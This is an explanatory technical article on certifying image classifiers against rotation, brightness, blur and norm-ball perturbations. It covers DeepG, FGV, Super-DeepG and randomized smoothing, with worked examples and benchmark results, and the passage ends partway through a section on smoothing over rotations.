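# Certifying image classifiers against rotation, blur and other parameterized transformations, and the limits of certification for unrestricted perturbations

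## What a robustness certificate promises, and about which images

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird", "stop sign" or "7". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which apply many simple arithmetic steps, using constants learned from labelled examples. They do well on ordinary test images but can fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to make the classifier return a wrong label. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that the network labels correctly and finds such a change that is too small for a person to notice.

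Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this. Most of those that rested on experiments alone later failed against stronger attacks, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount. An experiment of this kind shows only that one particular attack found nothing. A robustness certificate puts a proof in its place. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, and S(x) for the perturbation set, the set of altered versions of x on which f has to keep its answer. A certificate for x is a proof, or a statement with a stated confidence, that

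f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in S(x).

A certificate applies to one image at a time, so a classifier may have one for one photograph of a bird and none for the next. This is usually called "pointwise" robustness, a term *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also uses. The formula doesn't require f(x) to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "bird" satisfies it for any S(x).

Before anyone can prove something about every image in S(x), they need a rule, such as an inequality or a formula, that determines which grids of pixel values belong to the set. "Every image that a person would still call a bird" is not such a rule as it stands, because nobody knows how to write it as a condition on pixel values.

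A verifier (the program that looks for the proof) checks a specification, a mathematical statement of inputs and required outputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes it in two parts: a precondition on the inputs, here that x′ lies in S(x), and a postcondition on the outputs, here that the label stays the same. He contrasts image recognition with the factorial function, which has a mathematical definition, so Alan Turing could prove in 1949 that a program computed it correctly. Recognizing a cat has no such definition, which is why people train networks to do it. A verifier can therefore check only a partial specification, which stands in for part of what people mean by correct classification. Researchers have studied robustness on a chosen S(x) more than any other partial specification.

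### Balls and transformations

The most common choice of S(x) is a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance r of x, {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r}. Two distances matter here, both computed on pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The maximum distance is the largest difference at any single pixel.

A perturbation set can also be defined by a parameterized transformation, a function T(x, a) that alters an image x according to a few numbers a. The set is {T(x, a) : a in A}, where A is the permitted range. For rotation, a is the angle, and A might run from −30 to 30 degrees. Rotation, blur and brightness changes are called semantic transformations because people describe them in terms of content or viewing conditions, not as small changes to separate pixels. They can cause errors even when chosen at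 random. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) changed brightness at random within ±40 per cent, and the accuracy of a strong classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell from 74.4 to 21.8 per cent.

Brightness also shows how badly a ball fits such a set. Adding 0.2 to every pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image, the format of the MNIST handwritten digits, moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(784 × 0.2²) = 5.6 if no pixel was brighter than 0.8. But the brightness shifts up to 0.2, given by T(x, a) = x + a with a between 0 and 0.2, form a straight line segment in the 784-dimensional space of such images, and the single number a fixes a position on it.

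A Euclidean ball around x needs a radius of 5.6 to contain that segment, and a ball that large also contains many other images. Changing one pixel from black to white moves an image a distance of 1, and changing 31 pixels moves it √31, about 5.57. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, a distance of at most √20, about 4.5. A classifier that labels the 3 correctly and has a certificate for the ball of radius 5.6 around it must therefore label the 5 as a 3 too. In the experiments of *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), robust training on MNIST already failed to converge once the Euclidean radius passed 3.8, even though the network only had to distinguish 3s from 7s.

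Under the maximum distance, the same brightness shift measures only 0.2, but the ball of that radius is a box in which each of the 784 pixels can independently go up or down by as much as 0.2. A certificate therefore has to cover every resulting pattern of speckle as well as the evenly brightened image. A wider brightness range soon makes the task hopeless. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, note that at a radius of 0.5 any image can become the same uniform half-grey.

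Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, make the general argument that most grids of pixel values are noise, that a ball large enough to contain the transformed images also contains far more than the transformation can produce, and that bounds over so large a set become too loose to prove anything. The mismatch is worse for photographs because the Euclidean length of a brightness shift grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and adding 0.2 to each moves the image by about 78, whereas the main ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues are for radii from 0.5 to 3.

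### Bounds and votes

One family of methods computes bounds on the network's values layer by layer. A typical unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on max(0, z), an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). In an example from Albarghouthi, the first input lies in [0, 1] over the whole perturbation set, the second lies in [2, 3], and the unit computes 2x₁ + x₂. The sum is at least 2·0 + 2 = 2 and at most 2·1 + 3 = 5, and the ReLU leaves [2, 5] unchanged. With an extra constant of −3 in the sum, the interval would be [−1, 2] and the ReLU would cut it to [0, 2]. The verifier repeats this for every unit until it has an interval for the final score of each label. If the lowest possible score of one label exceeds the highest possible score of every other, the classifier assigns that label to all of the infinitely many images in the set.

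Interval arithmetic takes little computation, and its intervals may be too wide but never too narrow. For example, a network that adds x to −x always outputs 0. For x in [0, 1], however, the intervals for x and −x are [0, 1] and [−1, 0], which add up to [−1, 1] because the calculation treats x and −x as unrelated. The same thing happens with the brightness segment. Its pixels rise together, but one interval per pixel records only that each lies in a range of width 0.2. The segment therefore becomes a box, and the advantage of having a single parameter is lost. Tighter methods keep linear relations between each pixel and the parameter, and verifiers for rotation depend on them.

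A related method limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. If the gap between the top score and any other changes by at most K per unit of distance, a gap of at least m guarantees the label within a distance of m/K. Keeping K small is difficult because the bound for the whole network comes from multiplying the bounds for its layers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks of up to two billion parameters in which no layer increases Euclidean distances.

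The other family treats the network as a black box. In randomized smoothing, the certificate applies to a new classifier g, which adds random noise to many copies of x, runs each copy through the base network f, and returns the most frequent label. If x′ is close to x, their noisy copies have largely overlapping distributions, so a label that wins by a large majority at x also wins at x′. A formula converts the size of the majority into a radius within which g's label cannot change. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on how often f returns it, which took 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. For some transformations, the same method works with random blur or random brightness changes instead of noise.

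Deterministic verification computes a proof with no chance of sampling error, although it often assumes exact arithmetic, which real hardware only approximates. A smoothing certificate is probabilistic. Its failure probability, at most 0.1 per cent in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, is the chance that an unlucky draw of noisy copies led to a radius that is too large. Unless that happened, g keeps its label on every image in the ball, so the figure is not the share of those images that may get a different label. The certificate applies only to g. The base network may have adversarial examples as close as ever, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the vote for each prediction. In practice, a program estimates the vote from a limited number of copies and abstains when the result is close, and an attacker can sometimes force it to abstain.

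In both families, a proof can fail even when there is no counterexample, that is, no x′ in S(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Suppose the bounds place the correct label's score in [0.15, 0.4] and its rival's in [0.1, 0.2]. The overlap may come from a real image that the network gets wrong or only from loose bounds, and we cannot tell which from the intervals alone. Smoothing can also understate robustness. A base network that returns the same label for every image is robust at any distance, yet 100,000 unanimous votes certify, at 99.9 per cent confidence, a radius of only about four times the standard deviation of the noise.

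Some verifiers are complete, meaning that if they fail to certify an image, a counterexample exists, but they take longer to run. Li, Xie and Li describe complete verification as NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Albarghouthi estimated in 2021 that such methods could handle networks with up to around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which were small even then.

### Certified accuracy and the choice of the set

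Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies for the stated perturbation set. A proof can fail on an image where the classifier is robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are classified correctly and robustly. Attacks give an upper bound on the same share.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 37 per cent at a radius of 1, using smoothed classifiers with ordinary accuracies of 67 and 57 per cent respectively. A radius of 1 is enough to change a thousand pixels by 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. The deterministic certificates of Hu and colleagues reached 22.4 per cent at radius 1 in 2026, about 8 points above earlier networks of this type but still well below the 37 per cent that smoothing achieved in 2019. Neither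 figure is directly comparable with the 30.4 per cent that Li, Rimanic and colleagues reached for rotations within 30 degrees, because a certified accuracy depends on the set of perturbations it covers.

Certified accuracy can also be high when the certified sets include images that should get a different label. Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a maximum distance of 0.4, altered test digits within that distance to change what people would see, and asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with people on 60 per cent of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12 per cent of those the researchers altered by hand. The proofs were valid, but the certified sets included legible images of other digits, for which the certificates guaranteed the classifier's original answer.

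A better distance would solve this problem if someone could build one. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance under which any two images with the same human label are closer together than any two with different labels. They prove that constructing it is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

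A certificate does not rule out errors outside the ball. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that people label clearly and the classifier labels wrongly, regardless of how it was made. This is close to the broadest definition of an adversarial example in the literature. Researchers turned to small perturbations largely because the broad definition requires a human judgment for every image, and a verifier has no formula for that judgment.

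Albarghouthi says he is one of the verification researchers who think specification is harder than verification. For image classifiers, the hard question is who supplies S(x) and what a user must then trust. In the brightness example, whoever wrote x + a and chose 0.2 supplied S(x). A user who accepts the proof must still believe that real changes in light resemble adding one constant to every pixel. The resemblance fails at the white end of the scale, because no pixel can go above 1.

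## Proving robustness to rotation with bounds on every pixel: DeepG and its successors

A brightness change takes one short formula. Rotation takes two: one gives the place in the original image from which each pixel of the rotated image gets its value, and the other gives the value when that place falls between pixels. Put the origin at the centre of the image and consider the pixel at (u, v) after a rotation by the angle a. Its value comes from the point

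(u′, v′) = (u cos a + v sin a, −u sin a + v cos a)

in the original. This is the inverse rotation. A program works backwards from each output pixel so that no output pixel stays empty. The source point rarely lands exactly on a pixel, and the usual remedy is bilinear interpolation:

I(u′, v′) = Σ p(n, m) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − n|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − m|).

Here p(n, m) is the value of the original pixel at (n, m), and the sum runs over all pixels. Each factor is zero at a distance of one pixel or more, so only the four pixels around the source point contribute. If the source point lies 0.3 pixels right of the lower-left pixel and 0.6 pixels above it, the weights are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for the lower left, 0.12 for the lower right, 0.42 for the upper left and 0.18 for the upper right.

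As the angle grows, the source point moves along a circular arc. The output value changes smoothly while the point stays inside one square of four pixels. When the point crosses into the next square, two new pixels replace two of the four, and the slope of the value changes abruptly while the value itself stays continuous. For an output pixel 10 pixel widths from the centre of an MNIST digit, the source point travels about 5 pixel widths over 30 degrees, so a plot of the pixel's value against the angle is a jagged line that rises and falls with the strokes the arc passes through.

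These two formulas define the perturbation set, so a certificate for rotation covers only the images they generate. Those images typically have black corners, where the source point falls outside the original. A tilted camera records real scenery in the corners and does not resample an existing image, so anyone applying the certificate to its photos has to assume that these differences are harmless.

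### Three steps to a line that holds for every angle

As with brightness, one interval per pixel would ignore that all the pixels change together. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which encloses each pixel's value, as a function of the rotation angle, between two straight lines. This helps because a network computes many differences between pixels. Suppose two pixels both lie between 0.1a and 0.1a + 0.02 as the angle a goes from 0 to 2 degrees. Intervals would give both pixels the range [0, 0.22], so their difference could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.22. With the lines, the 0.1a terms cancel and the difference stays within ±0.02.

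DeepG first samples some angles and computes the pixel's value at each. It then uses linear programming to find the line that stays on or below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap to them. The true curve may still dip below this line between samples.

The second step concerns the residual, r(a) = pixel value − line, which must never be negative if the line is to be a lower bound. DeepG applies interval arithmetic to the derivative to compute L, a limit on how much r can change per degree. This limit holds even across kinks, because the slope is bounded on both sides of each one.

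In the third step, DeepG divides the range of angles into subintervals and evaluates r at the midpoint m of each. Every angle in a subinterval of width w is within w/2 of m, so r is at least r(m) − L·w/2 throughout the subinterval. The smallest of these bounds is a lower bound on r over the whole range. If it is negative, DeepG lowers the line by its absolute value, which makes the line a valid lower bound at every angle in the range. DeepG finds an upper line the same way, with the signs reversed.

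Suppose a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees and changes linearly in between. The best lower line through these samples is 0.2 + 0.1a, where a is the angle in degrees. The residual, the pixel value minus this line, is 0 at both ends and 0.2 in the middle. Suppose also that the second step bounds the residual's slope by 0.3 per degree. Splitting the range into four subintervals of 0.5 degrees puts the midpoints at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, where the residual is 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05. The residual is therefore guaranteed to be at least 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.025, and lowering the line by 0.025 gives the final lower line, 0.175 + 0.1a.

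In this example the first line was already valid, so the shift only loosens the bound. It arises because the slope bound of 0.3 exceeds the residual's true slope of 0.2. Eight subintervals would halve the shift to 0.0125, and a single one would raise it to 0.1. In Balunović and colleagues' example, the shift is necessary. Five samples from a digit rotated by up to 45 degrees give the line 1.07 − 0.90a, with a in radians, and the search finds that this line exceeds the true curve by up to 0.08 between the samples. Subtracting this excess and a further 0.02 for the search's tolerance gives the valid line 0.97 − 0.90a.

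DeepG repeatedly splits the subinterval with the worst bound until the guaranteed minimum is within a chosen tolerance of the true one. Balunović and colleagues prove that the lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks, but a modest amount of computation is enough in practice. For rotations within 2 degrees combined with scaling within 5 per cent, DeepG certified 96.5 per cent of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and computing the lines took 1.2 seconds. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised the share to 98.2 per cent and the time to 46 seconds.

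DeepG's linear bounds certified far more images than interval bounds did. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8 per cent of the images, compared with 7.1 per cent for intervals. For digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction, the figures were 77 per cent and zero. For rotations within 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten categories, the figures were 87.8 and 28.4 per cent. These percentages exclude images that the network misclassifies before any transformation, so they are higher than certified accuracy as defined above. DeepG's 87.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 65 of 100 test images.

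Besides good bounds on the pixels, a proof needs a verifier that can propagate those bounds through the network. For the 2-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12 per cent of digits on a network with ordinary training and 77 per cent on a network of the same design trained with shifted digits and adversarial pixel noise. A random search found damaging shifts for 52 per cent of images on the ordinary network and 1 per cent on the other, so much of the difference came from the ordinary network's actual vulnerability to shifts. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 units, computing the linear pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and the whole verification took 528 seconds.

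### Cheap intervals and bent lines

Semantify-NN (Mohapatra and colleagues, 2020) instead rewrites the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier, so that an existing verifier can process the two as one network. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that this gives looser results because the verifier bounds every operation separately, and the slack from each cosine, product and maximum adds up. Balunović and colleagues had measured a similar loss. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, linear bounds that they designed for the individual operations certified 14 per cent of images, compared with 90 per cent for linear bounds that DeepG fitted to the whole transformation.

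In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) returned to plain intervals and made them extremely fast to compute. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes an interval for each weight only once. It discards the zeros, typically more than 99 per cent of the weights, and applies the rest to a whole batch of images in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Because plain intervals give loose bounds, FGV splits the range of angles into many tiny pieces and certifies each separately.

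The speed allowed Yang and colleagues to put the verifier inside the training loop, which no one had done for a deterministic verifier of geometric changes. In each training step they draw a random parameter value a and minimize

κ · loss(scores at a) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores on [a − ν, a + ν]).

The worst-case scores consist of interval arithmetic's lower bound on the correct label's score and its upper bound on every other label's score. The width ν sets the size of the small piece around a, and κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training. The network is therefore trained to be easy to verify as well as accurate.

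On MNIST, for rotations within 30 degrees, this network and FGV reached a certified accuracy of 94.2 per cent over all 10,000 test images, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. DeepG, on a network with adversarial training, reached 86 per cent on 100 images, taking 19 seconds per image. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict steering angles from road photographs. For rotations within 2 degrees, its average certified error, the largest error the bounds allow, was 8 degrees. For a network with ordinary training, the bounds allowed any steering angle in the 180-degree range. The certified network's ordinary error was 5.4 degrees, compared with 6.1 for the network with ordinary training and 4.9 for one with a standard remedy for overfitting.

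Batten and colleagues moved in the opposite direction, towards tighter bounds on wider ranges. They replace each straight line with a bent one, using the minimum of several lines as the upper bound and the maximum of several lines as the lower bound. Their experiments use two lines for each bound. In the worked example, the pixel's curve rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and falls to 0.4, and the lines 0.2 + 0.3a and 0.6 − 0.1a together follow that peak exactly. The best single upper line leaves twice the area between the bounds (before any shift). Using two lines helps most when the curve has one sharp corner, and less when it has many.

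Their verifier, which solves a mixed-integer program, is also tighter than DeepG's, so only part of the improvement over DeepG comes from the bent lines. On the MNIST rotation task, DeepG certified 87.8 per cent of images. The stronger verifier raised this to 90.8 per cent with straight lines and 92.9 per cent with bent lines. On CIFAR-10 with small rotations and shears, DeepG certified 54.2 per cent, and the stronger verifier certified 65 per cent with straight lines and 66 per cent with bent lines, so almost all of the gain came from the verifier. The bent lines matter more when a single run covers the whole range. For a small convolutional network and rotations within 10 degrees, they raised the share of certified digits from 20 to 48 per cent.

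### Super-DeepG

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, April 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a system that keeps DeepG's mathematics but removes the parts that a GPU cannot run efficiently. The researchers work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and they eventually aim to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

Super-DeepG first replaces DeepG's linear programming solver. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise one could raise it slightly and reduce the gap. So for each sample, Super-DeepG uses a formula to find the best slope for a line through it, then keeps the line with the smallest average gap. The result is the same as DeepG's, but simple arithmetic produces it for all pixels at once. To find the shift, Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal subintervals and evaluates all the midpoints in one pass, as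 in the worked example, whereas DeepG repeatedly splits the worst subinterval. Guaranteeing DeepG's tolerance ε on a range of width W requires N to be at least L·W/(2ε).

The table compares the systems on 100 test images each, using networks that were not trained with FGV's bounds. Certified shares are out of all 100 images, so they cannot exceed the share the network classifies correctly without rotation.

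| Images and rotation range | Correct without rotation | Certified, FGV at its best | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, within 30° | 98% | 70% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, within 10° | 74% | 23% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| TinyImageNet, within 5° | 59% | 10% | does not scale | 18% | – | 3.73 |

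Super-DeepG's time on MNIST is 526 times shorter than DeepG's, but DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a GPU, so the speedup reflects both better mathematics and faster hardware. Super-DeepG certifies every MNIST image in the sample that the network classifies correctly, so tighter bounds could not certify any more. On TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 categories, 41 of every 100 images are classified correctly but not certified. The results do not show how many of these the network misclassifies at some angle and how many fail only because the bounds are loose.

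Still, 18 per cent is notable for a network not trained for geometric robustness. The best network that Yang and colleagues trained for the same rotations had a certified accuracy of 17.4 per cent over the full test set, and its ordinary accuracy was only 32 per cent, compared with 59 per cent here. The 18 per cent comes from 100 images, so it is uncertain by several points, but certified training no longer has a clear lead on this task, and it lowers ordinary accuracy considerably.

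FGV is still faster on networks trained for it. On such an MNIST network, both systems certified about 94 per cent of images, but FGV took 0.002 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.17. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, however, FGV certified 23 per cent, and using pieces ten times smaller raised its time from 44 to 443 seconds without certifying any more images.

### Splitting the range, and the price of each parameter

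All these systems divide the range of angles into pieces and certify each one. The whole range is certified if every piece passes. Splitting helps because a short stretch of a jagged curve is nearly straight. In the worked example, cutting the range at 1 degree makes the curve exactly straight on each side, so the upper and lower lines coincide apart from the shift. Where a curve is smooth, halving a piece cuts the gap between the curve and its best line to about a quarter, but cuts the height of an interval only to about half.

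That is why DeepG's lines need so few pieces. Super-DeepG used 20 pieces of 1 degree for the CIFAR-10 result above, while FGV needed 100,000 pieces to certify a similar share, even on a network trained for it. Splitting the rotation range into smaller pieces can also help more than using a better bound. With 6-degree pieces on MNIST, the bent lines of Batten and colleagues certified 91 of 100 digits, while Super-DeepG certified 86. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98 and took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 28.3 seconds for the bent lines on different hardware.

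The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, because cutting each of d parameters into N parts yields Nᵈ cells. At 250 subintervals per parameter, which was enough for the MNIST rotations, the shift step evaluates 250 midpoints for one parameter, 62,500 for two and more than 15 million for three. The number of pieces the verifier must check grows in the same way. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified translations of up to 1 pixel in steps of 0.2, which required 100 runs, with 10 pieces for the horizontal direction and 10 for the vertical. Perspective changes from a moving camera are harder to certify for the same reason, since they have up to six parameters for position and direction.

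One of FGV's MNIST tasks combined shear, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness. Yang and colleagues split the small ranges of shear, rotation and scaling into 16, 64 and 16 parts, which makes 16,384 pieces. They did not split the contrast and brightness ranges.

### Brightness, contrast and blur

This follows from the formula for contrast and brightness. A pixel x becomes (1 + α)x + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. In a verification task the image is fixed, so x is a known constant and the new value is linear in α and β. DeepG's linear bounds would therefore be exact. Another option is to put an exact layer in front of the network, with α and β as its only inputs and the pixel values as its weights. Clipping at black and white, which the simple formula x + a ignored, adds only two ReLUs per pixel value, because limiting a value z to the range from 0 to 1 is the same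 as computing max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1). Verifiers already handle ReLUs. All remaining looseness then comes from the network. With only two inputs, splitting their ranges also takes little computation.

Blur can take the same form with a suitable choice of parameter. A program blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. If only the kernel's size varies, bounds are unnecessary. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that a square kernel on a 28 by 28 image has a whole-number width from 2 to 28, so 27 runs of the classifier cover every case.

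*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) covers a continuous range of blur strengths by letting every kernel weight change linearly with a number z. At z = 0 the kernel leaves the image unchanged, and at z = 1 it applies the full blur. In the 3 by 3 kernel for diagonal motion blur, the centre has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two neighbours on the diagonal have weight z/3 each. A pixel of 0.9 with diagonal neighbours of 0.3 and 0.6 therefore becomes 0.9 − 0.3z. Since every pixel is linear in z, two ordinary convolutions give the constants for a first layer that computes the blurred image exactly from z, and the verifier searches only over z.

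The verifier settled every query in the main experiments, with either a proof or a counterexample. On ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, it proved robustness to the full range of 3 by 3 averaging blur for 32 of 50 CIFAR-10 images and found counterexamples for the other 18. With a 9 by 9 kernel it proved 10 and refuted 40, which is unsurprising for images so small. On MNIST, the results also depended on the blur's direction, with 36 of 45 queries proved for long vertical blurs but only 13 or 16 for diagonal ones.

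Brückner and Lomuscio also reimplemented an earlier method that covers every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. The method could not prove robustness in any case on any of their networks, even for 3 by 3 kernels. The verifier usually found a misclassified image within these pixel ranges, but there may be no single kernel that produces that image.

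The narrower method moves the kernel in a straight line from no blur to full blur, so the image at z = 0.5 is an equal mixture of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one. A camera that shakes half as far would instead produce a shorter streak. Each kernel length and direction also needs its own verification run. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) widens the set again with continuous ranges of kernels and adds independent pixel noise. Situational Intelligence's *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) applies certified training to motion blur from camera shake.

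Some blurs have no linear form. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, the sensor manufacturer's formula is not linear in its inputs, which are two position offsets, a spread and an intensity. The researchers trained a small network to imitate the formula, placed it in front of the detector and verified the two together. The proof therefore applies to the imitation rather than the formula. They justify the substitution by arguing that its error is negligible next to the sensor's noise, so a user has to trust that estimate as well as the manufacturer's formula.

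## Certifying brightness, blur and rotation by random sampling

The verifiers for rotation work through a network's internal arithmetic, and they need more computation as the network grows. Randomized smoothing only has to run the network, but when it adds noise to every pixel, it certifies a Euclidean ball, which is a poor match for a brightness change. TSS (Li and colleagues) and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) instead add noise to the parameter of the transformation. For brightness, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that the base network f predicts most often for images x + ε, where the random brightness shift ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

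### A radius for brightness

Suppose an attacker brightens x by a before g receives it. Shifting by a and then by ε is the same as shifting once by a + ε, so f now receives the images x + a + ε. These belong to the same one-parameter family as before, but the random shifts centre on a instead of 0. The proof therefore only has to compare two bell curves on a line, however many pixels the image has.

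Let pA be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes at x, and pB an upper bound on the share of any other label. Nothing else is known about f, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement of votes that fits these two numbers. For a positive shift, the winner loses most if f returns it for every shift below some threshold and for none above, because moving the bell curve to the right drains that side. The threshold has to be sΦ⁻¹(pA), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, the winner keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − a/s), and by the mirror-image argument a rival has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + a/s). The winner stays ahead as long as

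a < (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

and the same limit applies to darkening. Other proofs start from differential privacy or Rényi divergence, but this worst-case argument has given the best certificates, according to *Position* (2025).

With s = 0.3, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.15 × 2.56 = 0.38. At a shift of 0.2 the winning class still has at least 73 per cent of the votes, and at 0.38 its guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent. The formula is the same as for pixel noise, but the radius is now a change in brightness. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a brightness shift of 0.38 is a Euclidean distance of nearly 150.

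Brightness noise also does little harm to accuracy on unaltered images. On 500 ImageNet test images, Li and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for an ordinary network. They certified 70.0 per cent of the images for brightness changes within 40 per cent. To do this, they estimated pA from 100,000 random draws per image, with a failure probability of 0.1 per cent.

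The argument requires transformations to compose exactly, which clipping prevents. Raising a white pixel's brightness by 0.2 leaves it at 1, and lowering it by 0.2 then gives 0.8, although the two changes should cancel. Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without clipping, so some images in their perturbation set have values that no ordinary image file can store. Edges cause a similar problem when an image moves sideways. Shifts by whole pixels compose if the program fills the gap with a mirror image of the picture, but not if it fills it with black, because whatever leaves the frame is then lost. A program can also try every whole-pixel shift, since there are finitely many.

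### One-sided noise for blur

In Gaussian blur, the kernel's weights follow a bell curve, and the parameter a is the variance of that curve in squared pixels. Variances add, so blurring by a and then by b is the same as blurring by a + b, which means this transformation composes too. But its parameter cannot be negative, because blurring removes detail and no blur in the family restores it. Normally distributed noise would be negative half of the time, so the noise has to come from a distribution on the positive numbers.

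Exponential noise with rate r, whose density at z is r·e^(−rz), gives an especially simple bound. If an attacker blurs the image by a, every copy that f receives has a total blur of at least a. The original noise put a probability of 1 − e^(−ra) on weaker blurs, and none of those occur any more. In the worst case, all of them were votes for the winner. Above a, the new density is the old one multiplied by e^(ra), which raises every label's remaining votes by the same factor and cannot change their order. The winner therefore stays ahead if pA − (1 − e^(−ra)) > pB, or

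a < −log(1 − pA + pB)/r.

For r = 1 and the same probabilities as before, this is −log 0.2, about 1.61. At that point the attacker has removed 80 of the winning class's 90 percentage points, leaving it tied with the runner-up at 10 percent.

Normal noise of the same variance would give only 1.28, even if blur could be negative. With pA = 0.999 and pB = 0.001, the gap widens to 6.2 for exponential noise and 3.1 for normal noise. Li and colleagues also compared exponential noise with uniform noise and with a normal distribution folded onto the positive side, all at equal variance. Exponential noise had the largest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

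Certifying a wide range of changes requires nearly all the votes to agree. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 51.6 per cent of images against every Gaussian blur with a variance up to 36, or a standard deviation up to 6 pixels. They used a rate of 1/10, so the formula requires f to return the right label for more than 98.6 per cent of the random blurs. Doubling the rate, which halves the typical blur, raised the accuracy on unaltered images from 59.2 to 63.4 per cent. But it also raised the required share of votes to 99.96 per cent, and no images were certified for the same range.

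The certificate also covers only blurrier versions of the photograph it was computed on, so if that photograph was already blurred, the certificate does not cover the sharp original.

### Why two rotations do not make one

Every rotation resamples the image, and resampling twice has a different effect from resampling once. For example, shifting the pixel row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right by linear interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single whole-pixel shift of the original row gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two results are a Euclidean distance of 0.61 apart. Similarly, two rotations by 15 degrees produce a slightly different picture from one rotation by 30 degrees.

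If g votes over random angles, an attacker who rotates x first moves the centre of the noise and also adds a second interpolation. The network f may classify these twice-interpolated images differently from images rotated once.

Because of interpolation error, rotating an image by a and then b differs from rotating it once by a + b. Fischer and colleagues handle this error by nesting one vote inside another. The inner vote adds pixel noise and has a certified Euclidean radius of at least E. The outer vote rotates the image by random angles and counts the inner vote's label for each. If the interpolation error never exceeds E, the inner vote gives the same label to the twice-rotated image and the once-rotated one. Rotations then behave as if they composed, and the brightness formula applies to the angle. If the error exceeds E for a share ρ of the random angles, the formula still holds with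 pA − ρ and pB + ρ in place of pA and pB.

The strength of the guarantee then depends on how one finds E, and Fischer and colleagues offer three levels. The heuristic version leaves out the error and has no inner vote. It guarantees nothing, but it works well against the attack they tried, which picks the most damaging of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 26 per cent of the attacked images and the smoothed one 85 per cent. On ImageNet the figures were 56 and 76 per cent.

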